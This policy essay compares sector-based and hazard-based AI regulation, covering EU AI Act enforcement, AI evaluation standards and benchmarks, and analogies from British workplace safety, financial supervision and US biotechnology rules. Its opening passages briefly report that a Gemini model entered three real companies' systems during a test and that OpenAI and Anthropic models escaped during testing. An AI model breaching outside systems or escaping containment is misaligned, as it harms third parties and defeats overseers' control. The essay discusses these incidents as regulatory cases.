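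The Commission took a sharper tone in September, when its spokesman, Thomas Regnier, said that developers should "get their house in order" and that it could restrict, withdraw or recall models in extreme cases, according to *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (Cornelißen, 2026). *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough* (Soares, 2026) reports that a week later Google disclosed that one of its Gemini models had entered the systems of three real companies during a cybersecurity test.

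In October the Commission disclosed that the AI Office had sent requests about security, outside evaluation and the monitoring of models in use. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) linked the requests to the OpenAI and Anthropic incidents. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), which summarized the Euronews report, said the two companies had volunteered documents that the AI Office found insufficient. This is how the act should work on paper, because insufficient answers can lead to an evaluation of the model. The public record so far contains requests and warnings, but no fine or recall.

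Lawyers dispute whether the act covers these incidents, according to *'AI must remain under human direction'* (Constantin, 2026). One difficulty is that the act exempts research, testing and development work on a model before it reaches the market, and the models escaped during tests. Read strictly, the exemption would prevent the AI Office from acting when a new model's abilities are least understood.

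A good argument on the other side is that the act requires developers of systemic-risk models to assess and reduce risks that may come from a model's development, as well as from its sale and use. The exemption is also harder to claim for a model that is already on the market, and one of the two OpenAI models was the company's flagship, Sol. The duties on new models have applied since August 2025, but the power to enforce them began only after the July incidents.

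The EU is still settling its procedures for long cases. Rijo (2026) reports in *EU draft lets AI Office restart 5-year fining clock* that a draft published in October would let each of six investigative steps restart the five-year limit on imposing a fine, up to a maximum of ten years. Companies would see the evidence against them only through outside advisers. Longer time limits would help a small team investigate large companies, but the model might have been out of use for years by the time the team imposed a fine.

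## Standards bodies: general methods, sector methods and hazard lists

Standards bodies face the same choice when they write methods for checking AI. A standard can cover AI in general, one sector such as medicine, or one hazard such as chemical weapons. This choice largely determines whether the standard can include a pass mark, the minimum acceptable score for a system.

### General standards and sector profiles

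ISO/IEC 42001, which two international standards bodies published in December 2023, is a general standard for managing AI. An organization that follows it adopts a policy, names the people responsible, assesses risks, chooses controls, audits itself and corrects what goes wrong. An outside firm can certify that the organization does all this. A maker of hospital software and an advertising agency can both hold the certificate, but it does not show how often their products make mistakes.

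NIST's AI Risk Management Framework, a voluntary guide from January 2023, is similarly general. It divides risk management into four functions (govern, map, measure and manage) and leaves each organization to decide how much risk to accept. A profile adapts the framework to a particular use, and NIST gives hiring and fair housing as examples. A hiring profile could name the impact ratio as its measure and 0.8 as the level below which an employer must explain the result. The general framework could not do that, because an impact ratio is little use for judging a system that predicts equipment failures.

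NIST's framework also allows profiles that cut across sectors. The 2024 profile for generative AI lists 12 risks, including help with weapons, false statements and breaches of privacy. The framework can therefore support either sector methods or a hazard list.

### AILuminate's twelve hazards

AILuminate, a benchmark for chatbots that the industry consortium MLCommons released in December 2024, starts from hazards. It has 12 categories in three groups.

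| Group | Categories |
|---|---|
| Physical | Violent crimes, sex-related crimes, child sexual exploitation, suicide and self-harm, indiscriminate weapons |
| Nonphysical | Nonviolent crimes, hate, defamation, privacy, intellectual property |
| Contextual | Specialized advice (for example on health or law), sexual content |

Testers send the chatbot 12,000 hidden prompts and use a group of other models to check whether each answer breaks the benchmark's written rules. The grade depends on the share of answers that do. For most grades, MLCommons compares that share with a reference drawn from small open-weight models. The last column below assumes that 2% of the reference's answers break the rules.

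| Grade | Share of answers that break the rules | With a 2% reference |
|---|---|---|
| Excellent | Under 0.1% | Under 0.1% |
| Very Good | Less than half the reference's share | Under 1% |
| Good | 0.5 to 1.5 times the reference's share | 1% to 3% |
| Fair | 1.5 to 3 times | 3% to 6% |
| Poor | More than 3 times | Over 6% |

Only the top grade has a fixed threshold. The other grades are relative to the reference, so "Good" means about as safe as the reference, which may not be safe enough. If 1,000 people a day ask a chatbot about suicide and 2% get a harmful answer, 20 people a day get one. A crisis line operator would presumably find this intolerable, while a company that sells a coding assistant might see such a question once a month.

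The contextual group also shows the limits of a hazard list, because advice about a prescription may be a fault in a general chatbot but is the purpose of a clinical assistant.

### General methods first, then sector thresholds

*Standards for trustworthy AI in the European Union* (Bisconti and Galisai, 2026) proposes layering general and sector standards. The general layer defines families of tests, the steps a company must follow and the records it must keep. Sector profiles refer to those tests and add their own measures, operating conditions and pass marks.

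One example is a clinical triage tool, which sorts patients by urgency. The general standard would define how to test whether the tool copes with unfamiliar data and whether its confidence is calibrated, meaning, for example, that it is right about 80% of the time when it reports 80% confidence. The clinical profile would set a minimum sensitivity (the share of ill people the tool flags) and a minimum specificity (the share of healthy people it clears) at stated levels of disease prevalence. It would also require good calibration in each specified demographic group.

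Prevalence, the share of patients who have the illness, greatly affects how many of a tool's alarms are right. Suppose a tool has a sensitivity and a specificity of 90%, and 10,000 people use it. In a clinic where 20% of patients are ill, it raises 1,800 correct alarms and 800 false ones, so 69% of its alarms are right. In a screening program where 1% are ill, it raises 90 correct alarms and 990 false ones, so only 8% are right. A tool with acceptable scores for the clinic might therefore be useless in the screening program.

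A profile for automated driving would connect the general robustness tests to existing standards for roadworthiness and functional safety, which covers malfunctions in a vehicle's systems. A rail profile could reuse the same tests with different thresholds, so laboratories would not need new tools for each industry.

Bisconti and Galisai give two main reasons why a general standard cannot set the pass mark. The first is that tolerance for error varies with the sector's risks, laws and public expectations. A program that screens social media posts can miss a share of bad cases that would be unacceptable in medical diagnosis. The second is that AI is usually one component of a larger system. A program that predicts equipment failures has little direct effect, so the danger depends on how operators respond, for example whether too many false alarms lead them to ignore it.

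This argument is convincing for ordinary errors but weaker for capabilities that are dangerous in any setting, such as helping the public make nerve agents. A general standard could set a limit for those capabilities if evaluators agreed on how to measure them. The layered scheme also requires the provider to declare an intended purpose, but a general-purpose model has no single purpose.

The layers would not remove the need for hand-overs either. Inspectors would have to understand both layers, and Bisconti and Galisai warn that each authority might assume another is responsible for a particular control.

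### Europe's late standards

CEN and CENELEC, two organizations that write European standards, assigned their AI work to a joint committee, JTC 21. Its standards can have legal force. The European Commission reviews each one for compatibility with the AI Act, according to its *General FAQ*. If the Commission approves a standard and cites it in the EU's official journal, companies that follow it get a "presumption of conformity" with the matching requirements. They still have to obey the law, but they don't have to defend a method of their own.

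The Commission requested standards for high-risk systems in May 2023 and wanted them by April 2025. CEN and CENELEC missed that deadline and an extended one in August 2025, according to European Parliament Research's *AI Act*. In October 2025 they decided to skip the formal vote on a draft if the earlier consultation went well, and to leave any comments for the next version. CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) calls this "an exceptional and temporary measure".

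The first standard to gain the presumption was EN 18286, which covers quality management for companies that provide AI systems. CEN and CENELEC adopted it on July 12, 2026, and it took legal effect on October 14, according to Digital Policy Alert. CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) describes it as "not specific to any sector", which places it in the general layer. Portail Qualité, a Luxembourg government website, counts 18 published standards from JTC 21 and 35 in development, but EN 18286 was still the only one with the presumption in late October.

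The delay was one reason the European Parliament and Council amended the act in July, postponing the rules for sensitive uses such as hiring by 16 months and those for AI in regulated products by a year.

The new dates still leave companies little time. The draft standard on logging, the automatic recording of an AI system's activity, went out for consultation in May 2026, 15 months late. It is due to be published on May 30, 2027, according to iTeh Standards' *prEN 18229-1*. If it takes three months to go from adoption to legal effect, as EN 18286 did, companies will have about three months to use it before the rules for hiring tools apply in December 2027. The cybersecurity standard is due earlier, in January 2027, according to iTeh Standards' *prEN 18282*.

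Sector standards are further behind. The July amendments require the Commission to request standards that help manufacturers comply with both the AI Act and the product law for their sector, and the European Parliament and Council told it to do so "without undue delay". With such a standard, the maker of an AI scanner could use the same evidence to meet both sets of requirements.

The Commission had not requested any standards for general-purpose models by October. Instead, it points developers to the code of practice, which names four hazards but does not give a presumption of conformity. Europe's official standards work therefore covers only the product side of the act.

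In October the Commission proposed cutting the average time to write a European standard from six years to four, according to The Brussels Times' *EU proposal aims to slash standard-setting time amid innovation pressures* (2026). The Commission also wants clearer rules for "common specifications", a fallback when standards are not ready. Four years may be acceptable for record-keeping rules, which change slowly, but it is far too long for a set of test questions. *Interpreting Dual-Use Biology Benchmarks for Frontier AI* (Ellison, Lee and colleagues, 2026) found that many tasks in these benchmarks no longer provide useful information about new models.

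It also matters who sets the standards. A pass mark for a triage tool is partly a decision about how many missed illnesses are acceptable, and patients have as much interest in that decision as manufacturers do. In November the European Ombudsman, Teresa Anjinho, who investigates complaints about EU institutions, asked the Commission to make the development of AI standards more transparent (*Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI*, 2026).

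### NIST's platform, organized by task

In July 2026, NIST launched AI Technology Evaluation (AITE), a measurement platform that groups tests by task and field. This is closer to organizing by sector than by hazard. An organization supplies a task and unpublished data from its own field, developers volunteer their models, and NIST runs the tests. Because the data stay hidden, developers cannot train their models on the answers. *AITE Overview* describes three tasks, and *AITE Test Results* gives scores for one example model.

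| Task | Trials | How NIST scores it | Example model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read measurements of quantum dots, tiny structures that trap electrons | 641 | Mean squared error against experts' labels | 0.27 |
| Judge whether a set of genetic variants is correct | 10,000 | Average of the two error rates (false alarms and misses) | 0.56 |
| Spot a public safety event in three video frames | 3,000 | Weighted sum of the two error rates | 0.07 |

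Random guessing would score about 0.5 on the genetics task, so the example model did slightly worse than chance.

The weights in the video task set how much worse one error is than the other. Suppose detector A misses 10% of fires and raises false alarms in 1% of other scenes, while detector B misses 2% and raises false alarms in 9%. With equal weights of 0.5, both score 0.055. If a miss has a weight of 0.8 and a false alarm 0.2, A scores 0.082 and B scores 0.034, so B is clearly better. A central laboratory can run the test, but it needs the sector's judgment to set the weights, because whoever chooses them has to know the consequences of missing a fire and of sending out a crew for nothing.

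NIST does not set a pass mark or endorse products. It also warns in its *FAQs* against expecting similar results on new data and tasks. NIST (2026) plans to expand the platform in four phases to hundreds of tasks. Until then, a hospital choosing a model to write discharge letters will learn little from the platform.

### DualChem, organized by hazard

DualChem is a benchmark for one hazard, AI help with dangerous chemistry. Scale, which makes data and tests for AI, published it in October 2026 under a research agreement with CAISSI. The government chose the subject, according to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026).

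The benchmark has 600 questions on subjects such as designing molecules and purifying products. Chemists wrote them so that the same answer could help either a legitimate researcher or somebody making a weapon. Sehwag (2026), in *Introducing DualChem*, reports four kinds of result from tests of more than 30 models:

- **Accuracy:** Models answered about 50% of the questions correctly on average, and the best reached about 67%.
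- **Uplift:** People with bachelor's degrees in chemistry scored about 32% alone and 48% with a model's help.
- **Refusal:** Models often recognized that a question could be dangerous but usually answered it anyway.
- **Judgment of severity:** Models' ratings of how dangerous a question was agreed only weakly with experts' ratings.

The uplift result is the most useful for judging risk because it comes from testing people and models together, as AISI's study of virus protocols did. The increase of 16 percentage points is large, but the participants had already studied chemistry. A beginner might gain more from the explanations or be unable to use them.

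*Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, from the Washington research institute CSIS, suggests that evaluators running such a test should also state the harmful outcome and the threshold they are testing for, who the attacker is, what that person can already do, and which obstacle the model removes. The published DualChem results cover part of this. They do not include a score at which a model becomes too dangerous to release, and Max Fenkell of Scale told FedScoop that the government should make policy decisions.

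The refusal results would be hard to turn into a pass mark even for a single hazard. A model that refused every ambiguous question would be safer if a poisoner used it, but nearly useless to a drug company. A regulator might reasonably want strict refusals in a public chatbot and looser ones in a product sold only to verified laboratories, so evaluators applying this hazard test also need to know something about where the model will be used.

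### Could accredited evaluators make the structure matter less?

If every evaluator used the same methods, it might matter less whether it worked for a sector regulator or a hazard institute. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) proposes a system of private auditors that could work this way. (It is unrelated to the Treasury's clearinghouse for software flaws.) The proposal has four parts:

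1. Congress creates a federal clearinghouse that oversees AI auditing firms.
2. The clearinghouse accredits auditors that meet minimum standards.
3. AI companies that opt in pay fees to fund the audits.
4. The clearinghouse, not the company, decides which auditor examines which company.

The fourth part would fix a weakness in New York City's audits of hiring tools, where the employer or vendor chooses and pays the auditor. An auditor who depends on a client for next year's work has a reason to be lenient. The authors prefer accredited private firms partly because they think recent Supreme Court decisions have weakened the independence and expertise of federal agencies.

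Shared methods would help most with detection. In the earlier example of ten models, 15 sectors and five hazards, accredited laboratories could run the 50 hazard tests and give all 15 regulators the results in the same format. A medical regulator could trust a laboratory's test of a model without access to the model or hiring people to repeat the test. It would also know what the score meant, because the method would be public even if the questions were secret.

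The regulators would still have to make 750 decisions about what the findings mean for their own firms. Sector profiles could reduce that work by setting thresholds in advance, at least for tests whose link to harm is well understood.

Accreditation would not give anyone power over a developer. The proposal makes the fees optional, so a company that expected a bad result could stay out. A law could make audits compulsory, or large customers could refuse to buy unaudited models. Fathom's *Independent Verification Goes Mainstream* reports that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and a bipartisan draft in Congress are moving toward independent verification, though Fathom advocates this approach.

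A clearinghouse would also have to decide what each auditor is competent to do. Being able to test a model's knowledge of pathogens does not qualify a firm to judge a triage tool, so the clearinghouse would have to accredit auditors by sector, by hazard or by some mixture of the two. Its choice would be less permanent than a government agency's, because a firm can qualify in several categories and the clearinghouse can add new ones without a new statute.

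Common methods also have a drawback. If every accredited auditor works from the same list of 12 hazards, they will all overlook any hazard that isn't on it. Separate regulators with different methods waste effort repeating tests, but one of them may notice something that the standard test leaves out.

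## Earlier choices between sector and hazard: workplace safety, finance and biotechnology

Governments argued about how to divide their work long before AI. The classic account is "Notes on the Theory of Organization" (1937) by Luther Gulick, who was advising President Franklin Roosevelt on reorganizing the federal government. Gulick named four bases for grouping public employees.

| Basis | What the group has in common | Example from AI |
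|---|---|---|
| Purpose | A service or goal | A team that works to prevent biological attacks |
| Process | A skill or profession | A team of people who know how to test models |
| People or things served | A set of clients or objects | A regulator for banks and their customers |
| Place | An area | New York State's AI office |

A government cannot have the full benefit of all four. If a city sets up departments for schools, fire and health, it spreads its lawyers and engineers among them. If it puts all the lawyers in one office, the schools have to share them with the other departments.

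In *The Proverbs of Administration*, the economist and political scientist Herbert Simon (1946) argued that such principles could not settle anything because, like proverbs, they tend to come in contradictory pairs. In one of his examples, a health department asks to take over health care in schools because it controls every other part of public health, and the school board asks for the same staff because it looks after every other part of a child's day. Both arguments are reasonable, but the first groups staff by purpose and the second by the people they serve, which Simon calls "clientele", and the principles do not show which basis should prevail. An AI institute and a medical regulator could have the same argument over a team that tests chatbots' medical advice.

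Simon also objected to the labels, because which one fits a unit depends on the larger body it belongs to. A unit that looks after schoolchildren's health in one county is organized by place if it is part of a statewide service for schoolchildren, and by clientele if it is part of a county service for children of all ages. Likewise, a cyber team inside a banking supervisor is a hazard team within a sector-organized body. Simon doubted that moving such a unit would change its work much, and mocked the "rather mystical faith in the potency of bureau-shuffling".

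Another of his examples suggests that the location does matter when people disagree. Suppose a city's training officer advises the police training officer, who reports to the police chief. If the city's training officer and the chief disagree about training, the chief's view prevails, because only the chief can give orders. AISI is in much the same position as the city's training officer when a developer or regulator rejects its advice.

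Simon proposed treating the principles as criteria and weighing them against each other, as an architect weighs closet space against a larger living room. This requires knowing who makes each decision and what influences them, which an organization chart seldom shows. Georgiou argues in *A Blast at the Past* that Simon's attack on Gulick was flawed and misleading. Simon conceded that Gulick had considered when each basis might work best. Simon's more lasting complaint was that nobody had used data to show that one arrangement outperformed another. Three later reorganizations provide some evidence, though each changed several things at once.

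### Workplace safety: seven inspectorates into one

In 1970 the British government asked a committee chaired by Lord Robens, who ran the nationalized coal industry, to review safety at work. About 1,000 people were dying at work each year, and about half a million were being injured. The committee's report, *Safety and Health at Work* (1972, reproduced in Payne 2018, *Questions on Notice from EESBC's public hearing*), found nine groups of safety laws, supported by nearly 500 sets of detailed rules. In England, five government departments, seven inspectorates and local authorities enforced them. Separate inspectorates covered factories, mines, farms, explosives, nuclear sites, radioactive waste and industrial air pollution.

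This mixture of sectors and hazards had grown up one law at a time. A chemical works could come under four acts and be visited by several sets of inspectors, while about five million people, including workers in hospitals, schools and airports, had no safety law covering their workplace.

The committee's most vivid example was Dudgeons Wharf in London, where contractors were demolishing empty oil tanks in 1969. The fire brigade visited and thought the site might legally be a factory, which would make it the factory inspectors' responsibility. The inspector who came was unsure whether factory law or construction rules applied, and asked a superior. The question was still unresolved two weeks later, when a tank exploded and killed five firefighters and a worker. The explosives inspectors had not been involved, because the law on storing petroleum did not cover this oil. The committee said officials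 had spent their time working out which law applied when they needed to know which expert could best advise, though it did not blame the explosion on the legal confusion.

It gave two other reasons for a merger. Dust, noise, electrical faults and toxic chemicals cause similar injuries in a mine, a mill and a barn, so it was wasteful for each inspectorate to hire its own engineers. The committee also found little sign that the inspectorates shared what they knew. Divided responsibility also delayed new rules. Officials from several departments had been discussing controls on dangerous substances such as liquefied petroleum gas since 1968, and four years later they had apparently reached no firm conclusions.

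Mining and farming interests wanted to keep their own inspectors. They argued that mines have unique hazards, and that farms are small, scattered and exposed to the weather. The committee replied that many industries are unusual, and that one factory law already covered trades as different as shipbuilding and chemicals. It proposed to keep the specialists but put them in one organization. About 30 area offices would each have a mix of inspectors suited to local industry, with pottery specialists in north Staffordshire, for example. Employers had told the committee they wanted to discuss safety with somebody who knew their industry.

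Parliament adopted most of the recommendations through the Health and Safety at Work Act 1974, according to The National Archives. The Health and Safety Executive (HSE) began work in 1975. It covered a broad type of harm wherever people worked, and employed both sector and hazard specialists. Unlike AISI, it had legal power, and its inspectors could order an employer to fix a danger or stop work at once.

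### Did the merger save lives?

The rate of fatal injuries at work fell by 88% between 1974 and 2019/20. In *What difference did Robens make?*, Spence (2022) tried to work out how much of the fall was due to the reforms. He had been HSE's chief statistician, so he knew the data well but had a stake in the result.

| | Average yearly change in Britain after the reforms | Britain in the decade before Robens | France, over a similar later period |
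|---|---|---|---|
| Fatal injury rate | −4.8% | −3.5% | −4.4% |
| Non-fatal injury rate | −4.0% (from 1986/87) | +1.2% | −2.4% |

The 88% fall looks less impressive in this comparison. If the fatal injury rate had kept falling by 3.5% a year, it would have dropped by nearly 80% over the same period. France did almost as well as Britain without adopting the British system. The figures for non-fatal injuries are more favorable to the reforms, but employers report these injuries less reliably than deaths.

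People also moved into safer jobs. Research for HSE found that non-fatal injury rates fell by about a third between 1986 and 2003, and that the shift from occupations such as mining and manufacturing to service work would alone have cut them by about 20%, or about 60% of the improvement. Spence notes that other rich countries went through similar shifts, so the shift does not explain why Britain improved faster than most of them on non-fatal injuries. He credits the new system with part of the fall in injuries but could not judge its effect on work-related illness.

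Not all of that credit belongs to the merger, because the 1974 act also covered millions of workers for the first time and replaced many detailed rules with general duties on employers. The Robens report described the move away from detailed rules as the more important change. It blamed accidents mainly on apathy, said that a mass of outside rules encouraged it, and called for firms to take more responsibility for their own safety. History of OSH's *Reflections on Robens* notes that critics called this philosophy naive. The national figures cannot show what would have happened if Britain had kept seven inspectorates and given them the new law.

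Progress has since slowed, and the fatal injury rate has been roughly flat for about a decade, apart from the pandemic years, according to HSE's *Work-related fatal injuries in Great Britain, 2025* (2025). Forbes Solicitors' *HSE publishes latest work-related fatal injury and mesothelioma death statistics* (2026) reports 126 deaths in 2025/26 and 128 the year before. These counts leave out hazards that kill slowly, such as asbestos and dust. HSE estimates that past exposure to such hazards at work causes about 13,000 deaths a year, roughly a hundred times as many as accidents do.

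### The parts that left

HSE has lost several groups of specialist inspectors. The inspectors of industrial air pollution went to the environment department in 1987. Railway inspectors, who had joined HSE only in 1990, moved in 2006 to the regulator that oversees the railways' finances and performance. The nuclear inspectors became the separate Office for Nuclear Regulation in 2014, partly so it could offer the pay and conditions needed to recruit scarce experts.

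After a fire at Grenfell Tower in London killed 72 people in 2017, the government created a Building Safety Regulator inside HSE. The regulator left HSE on January 27, 2026, as a step toward the single construction regulator that the Grenfell inquiry had recommended, according to the government press release *BSR becomes standalone body in landmark step towards single construction regulator* (2026). Mansbridge writes in *BSR to be brought out of HSE and given expanded powers* that the single regulator would combine twelve regulatory functions. The government's construction adviser said it would replace "a fragmented system" and bring together oversight of buildings, products and professions, according to FM Business Daily's *Plans announced for single construction regulator to raise standards across the sector* (2025).

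Robens had also complained of fragmentation, but used it to argue for the opposite design. In 1972 experts on one hazard were spread across several sector bodies, so Robens proposed uniting them across industries. The complaint after Grenfell was that several bodies each dealt with part of one industry, and the proposed remedy was to unite them within it. This fits the pattern Simon described. Both remedies can be right, because a tower block fire depends on how designers, manufacturers, builders and landlords deal with one another, while toxic dust harms the lungs in much the same way in any trade.

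The departures did less damage to the common system than they might have, because the rail and nuclear regulators still enforce the 1974 act. Britain divided the inspectors again but kept one general law. An AI law could similarly impose the same duties on all sectors and leave each regulator to enforce them in its own sector.

The arguments for pooling scarce experts and for placing sector specialists inside a general body both apply well to AI. An AISI with a few doctors and bank examiners on its staff would find it easier to explain its results to hospitals and banks. The reliance on self-regulation applies less well. Robens argued that safety depends on those who create the risks and those who work with them. In a factory these people work in the same place, but a frontier AI developer may never meet the patients who use its model.

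Workplace safety regulators also had far more organizations to oversee. In 1972 about 1,000 inspectors and 1,600 local authorities had to cover hundreds of thousands of workplaces, too many to inspect them all often. The EU's AI Office could reach most of the important model developers by writing to a few dozen companies, but it has less time to update its rules. Robens complained that chemical works in 1972 were still following rules from 1922, whereas a rule about a particular AI model can be out of date in months.

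### Finance: by type of firm or by objective

For most of the twentieth century, governments supervised finance by type of firm, with one authority for banks, another for insurers and a third for firms that traded shares and bonds. This worked while each type of firm sold different products. By the 1990s, banks were selling insurance and large groups were doing all three kinds of business, so similar products could face different rules depending on who sold them.

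Michael Taylor proposed an alternative in *Twin Peaks* (1995), a pamphlet for a London think tank. One commission would make sure that financial firms were sound enough not to bring down the system, and another that they treated customers fairly. Both would cover banks, insurers and securities firms. This is close to organizing by hazard, because each commission, or "peak", is responsible for one thing that can go wrong. Taylor thought that a single regulator with both jobs would tend to neglect one, and that the two can conflict. For example, forcing a weak bank to compensate customers is fair to them but may push the bank closer to failure.

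Australia adopted the idea first. A government inquiry led by the businessman Stan Wallis recommended it in 1997, and the following year the country set up one authority for the soundness of banks and insurers and another for market conduct and consumer protection. The central bank kept responsibility for the stability of the financial system.

Many experienced insurance supervisors left when the reorganization moved their work from Canberra to Sydney. In March 2001 HIH, one of Australia's largest insurers, collapsed with a shortfall estimated at up to A$5.3 billion. A royal commission found that the new authority had missed warning signs and acted slowly, though it did not blame the authority for the collapse. A government that merges AI evaluators could lose staff even more easily, since AI companies pay far more than governments do.

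Britain at first did the opposite. From 1997 it merged nine bodies into the Financial Services Authority, which supervised both soundness and conduct in all kinds of firm. In 2007 Northern Rock, a bank it supervised, suffered the first run on a British bank in more than a century. Ministers concluded that the authority had paid too little attention to banks' soundness, a problem Taylor had predicted. In 2013 they replaced it with two regulators, the FCA and the Bank of England's Prudential Regulation Authority.

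The 2008 financial crisis did not show that twin peaks works better. Australia came through it well, but China's demand for its minerals also helped. The Netherlands had adopted a version of twin peaks in 2002 and still had to rescue several of its largest financial groups.

### AIG

The best-known example of a risk building up in a gap between industry supervisors is at American International Group (AIG). AIG was one of the world's largest insurers, but a subsidiary called AIG Financial Products did much to ruin it. The subsidiary sold credit default swaps, contracts that work somewhat like insurance on a bond. The buyer pays a regular fee, and the seller pays out if the bond's issuer defaults.

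By the end of 2007 AIG had sold swaps on just under $80 billion of complex securities, many of them backed by risky American mortgages. If the securities lost value, or if credit agencies lowered AIG's own rating, AIG had to give the buyers cash as collateral, even if nothing had defaulted. A 30% fall in the securities' value could require up to $24 billion in collateral. On September 15, 2008 the agencies cut AIG's rating, and AIG could not find the cash. The next day the Federal Reserve agreed to lend it up to $85 billion, and the government's total commitment eventually reached about $182 billion.

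Several supervisors each had a view of part of the group.

| Part of the business | Who supervised it | What was missed |
|---|---|---|
| Insurance subsidiaries | State insurance departments | What the rest of the group had promised |
| The parent company | The Office of Thrift Supervision, because AIG owned a small savings bank | How dangerous the swaps were |
| The swaps | No regulator directly, because a law of 2000 exempted most of them | The total sold and the cash AIG might need |
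| Banks that bought the swaps | Banking supervisors | How many other banks relied on AIG |

The Office of Thrift Supervision had authority over the whole AIG group, although the usual account is that nobody was in charge. On paper it could compel AIG to change, but its expertise was in savings banks that made home loans, and it did not understand the risk in time. Its acting director later told Congress that it should have acted sooner on the swaps. Part of the trouble was also in AIG's state-supervised insurance companies, which had lent out their securities and invested the cash in mortgage bonds that lost billions.

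Congress responded with the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010. It abolished the Office of Thrift Supervision, brought most swaps under regulation and created the Financial Stability Oversight Council to look for risks that cross industries. The treasury secretary chairs the council, and its ten voting members include the heads of the main federal financial regulators and an insurance expert. A research office collects data for it. The council can also close a gap itself by placing a financial company that is not a bank under the Federal Reserve's supervision, if two-thirds of its members, including the chair, agree.

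The council has rarely used this power. It designated AIG and General Electric's finance arm in July 2013, three years after the act, and then two more insurers, Prudential and MetLife. MetLife sued, and in 2016 a judge overturned its designation, partly because the council had not considered what designation would cost the company. The council lifted the other three designations between 2016 and 2018.

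An AI version of the Financial Stability Oversight Council could bring together CAISI and the regulators of health, finance and employment. CAISI would report what a model can do, the regulators would report how much their sectors depend on it, and the new council could place a developer under one regulator's authority. No existing American body does all of this. The financial council's hardest task is identifying the next AIG among thousands of companies. The equivalent task would be easier in AI because so few companies can train a frontier model. But a developer could challenge the new council's decision in court, as MetLife did in finance.

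Many banks relied on the same seller, AIG, and each saw only its own contract. Hospitals, banks and employers that rely on the same general-purpose model are in a similar position. But a supervisor can add up AIG's promises in dollars and require it to hold enough capital to meet them. Nobody has a comparable unit for the harm a model might do, so a regulator could count the model's users but could not yet say how large a safety margin its developer needs.

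### Biotechnology: a general technology without its own regulator

In the 1980s the United States had to decide how to regulate genetic engineering, a technique that could be used to make a drug, a crop or a microbe that eats oil. Governments now face a similar question about AI. The White House's 1986 Coordinated Framework for Regulation of Biotechnology held that existing laws were mostly adequate, and that agencies should regulate products for the risks they pose, not because of the technique used to make them. It assigned food and drugs to the FDA, pesticides and many microbes to the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), and plants and plant pests to the Department of Agriculture.

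Britain made nearly the same choice in its 2023 white paper on AI. This arrangement suits products that resemble older ones. For example, the FDA already knew how to evaluate insulin and could use similar methods for insulin made by engineered bacteria.

It worked badly for the engineered mosquito. The British company Oxitec had altered *Aedes aegypti*, which spreads dengue and Zika, so that males carried a gene that would kill their offspring before adulthood. Oxitec wanted to test this in the Florida Keys by releasing males, which do not bite, to mate with wild females. This should shrink the wild population.

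Deciding who could approve the test took years.

1. Oxitec first approached the Department of Agriculture, which concluded in 2011 that the insect was outside its authority.
2. The FDA took the case. It treated the inserted DNA as a drug for animals, because the DNA was meant to change how the mosquito's body worked. Animal drug law normally asks whether a drug is safe for the animal, which is a strange question about a gene designed to kill an insect's young.
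3. In August 2016 the FDA found that the trial would have no significant effect on the environment. Residents of the proposed site voted against it that November.
4. In October 2017 the FDA announced that mosquitoes intended to reduce a mosquito population were pesticides, which made them the EPA's responsibility. Mosquitoes intended to prevent disease would stay with the FDA.
5. Oxitec applied to the EPA with a newer strain, in which only the female offspring die. The EPA approved a trial in 2020, and the company released its first mosquitoes in the Keys in spring 2021.

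The final rule depends on the maker's claims, as the rules for medical chatbots do. The EPA regulates a mosquito if the company says it reduces the number of mosquitoes, but the FDA regulates the same mosquito if the company says it prevents dengue. The framework caused only part of the ten-year delay, since much of it came from local opposition and the development of a new strain. But the FDA spent years on the case before it went to the EPA, which had long experience with pesticides.

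Other products had no regulator. In 2013 a group raised money online to sell house plants that glow in the dark. The Department of Agriculture's authority over a plant depended largely on whether it contained material from a plant pest or was made with one. The group planned to insert the genes without using a plant pest, so it needed no approval. The plants never glowed brightly enough to sell and would probably have been harmless, but a more dangerous plant made by the same method could also have been sold without approval.

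In *Preparing for Future Products of Biotechnology* (2017), a committee of the National Academies of Sciences, Engineering, and Medicine, which advise the US government, found the system complex and fragmented. It worried that some products might fall outside the system, and that the number and variety of new products expected over the next five to ten years could overwhelm the agencies. The committee called for more scientific staff, better methods of assessing risk, regular efforts to spot new kinds of product early, and a single point of entry where developers could ask which agency was responsible, but it did not recommend a single biotechnology regulator.

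The 1986 division has survived, with updates in 1992 and 2017, but its details remain unsettled. In 2020 the Department of Agriculture exempted many gene-edited plants that conventional breeding could also have produced. A federal court in California struck down the new rules in December 2024, and the department returned to its old ones.

A single point of entry would help people who make AI tools for one purpose, such as reading X-rays or ranking job applicants, quickly learn which regulator to talk to. Ireland's coordinator is meant to make this possible. A single point of entry would help less with a general-purpose model, which is used in hospitals, banks and personnel offices at the same time. The agencies could argue over whether the mosquito was a drug or a pesticide because the law required one answer, but sending a general-purpose model to any one of its regulators leaves the others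 without a say.

The agencies also had time to argue, because an engineered mosquito cannot be released without their approval. In most countries, developers can release general-purpose models without prior approval, and a decision that took ten years would come after the model had fallen out of use. Open-weight models do resemble released organisms in that nobody can recall them, which is a good reason to decide before the first release who should examine them.

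## Which risks each structure misses

Governments can miss a risk because nobody has written a rule about it, or because the body responsible for the rule cannot anticipate the risk. Two 2026 studies of what governments have written about AI indicate which risks have few rules and which organizations the rules apply to, but they cannot show whether anyone is well protected.

### What 684 American documents cover

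Hung and colleagues compared 684 federal documents on AI, covering January 2020 to January 2026, with ratings of sectors' vulnerability by 272 experts. They recorded which sectors and risks each document mentioned, and whether it set out specific measures or gave the subject only a few sentences. The experts rated each sector's vulnerability to each risk from 1 (not at all vulnerable) to 5 (extremely vulnerable).

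Finance had the widest gap between the ratings and the documents. The experts gave finance a median rating of 5 on 17 of the 24 risks, but in each of the seven risk domains, fewer than 30% of the documents mentioned it. Overall, only 93 of the 684 documents mentioned finance, while 415 mentioned national security.

The researchers calculated a gap for each pair of sector and risk:

Gap = (expert rating − 1) ÷ 4 − share of the risk's documents that mention the sector

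For finance and fraud, the rating of 5 becomes 1 on the new scale. About 20% of the documents on fraud mentioned finance, so the gap is 1 − 0.2 = 0.8. These figures are useful only for ranking sectors, because the gap would be zero only if every document on fraud mentioned finance, even one about cheating in schools.

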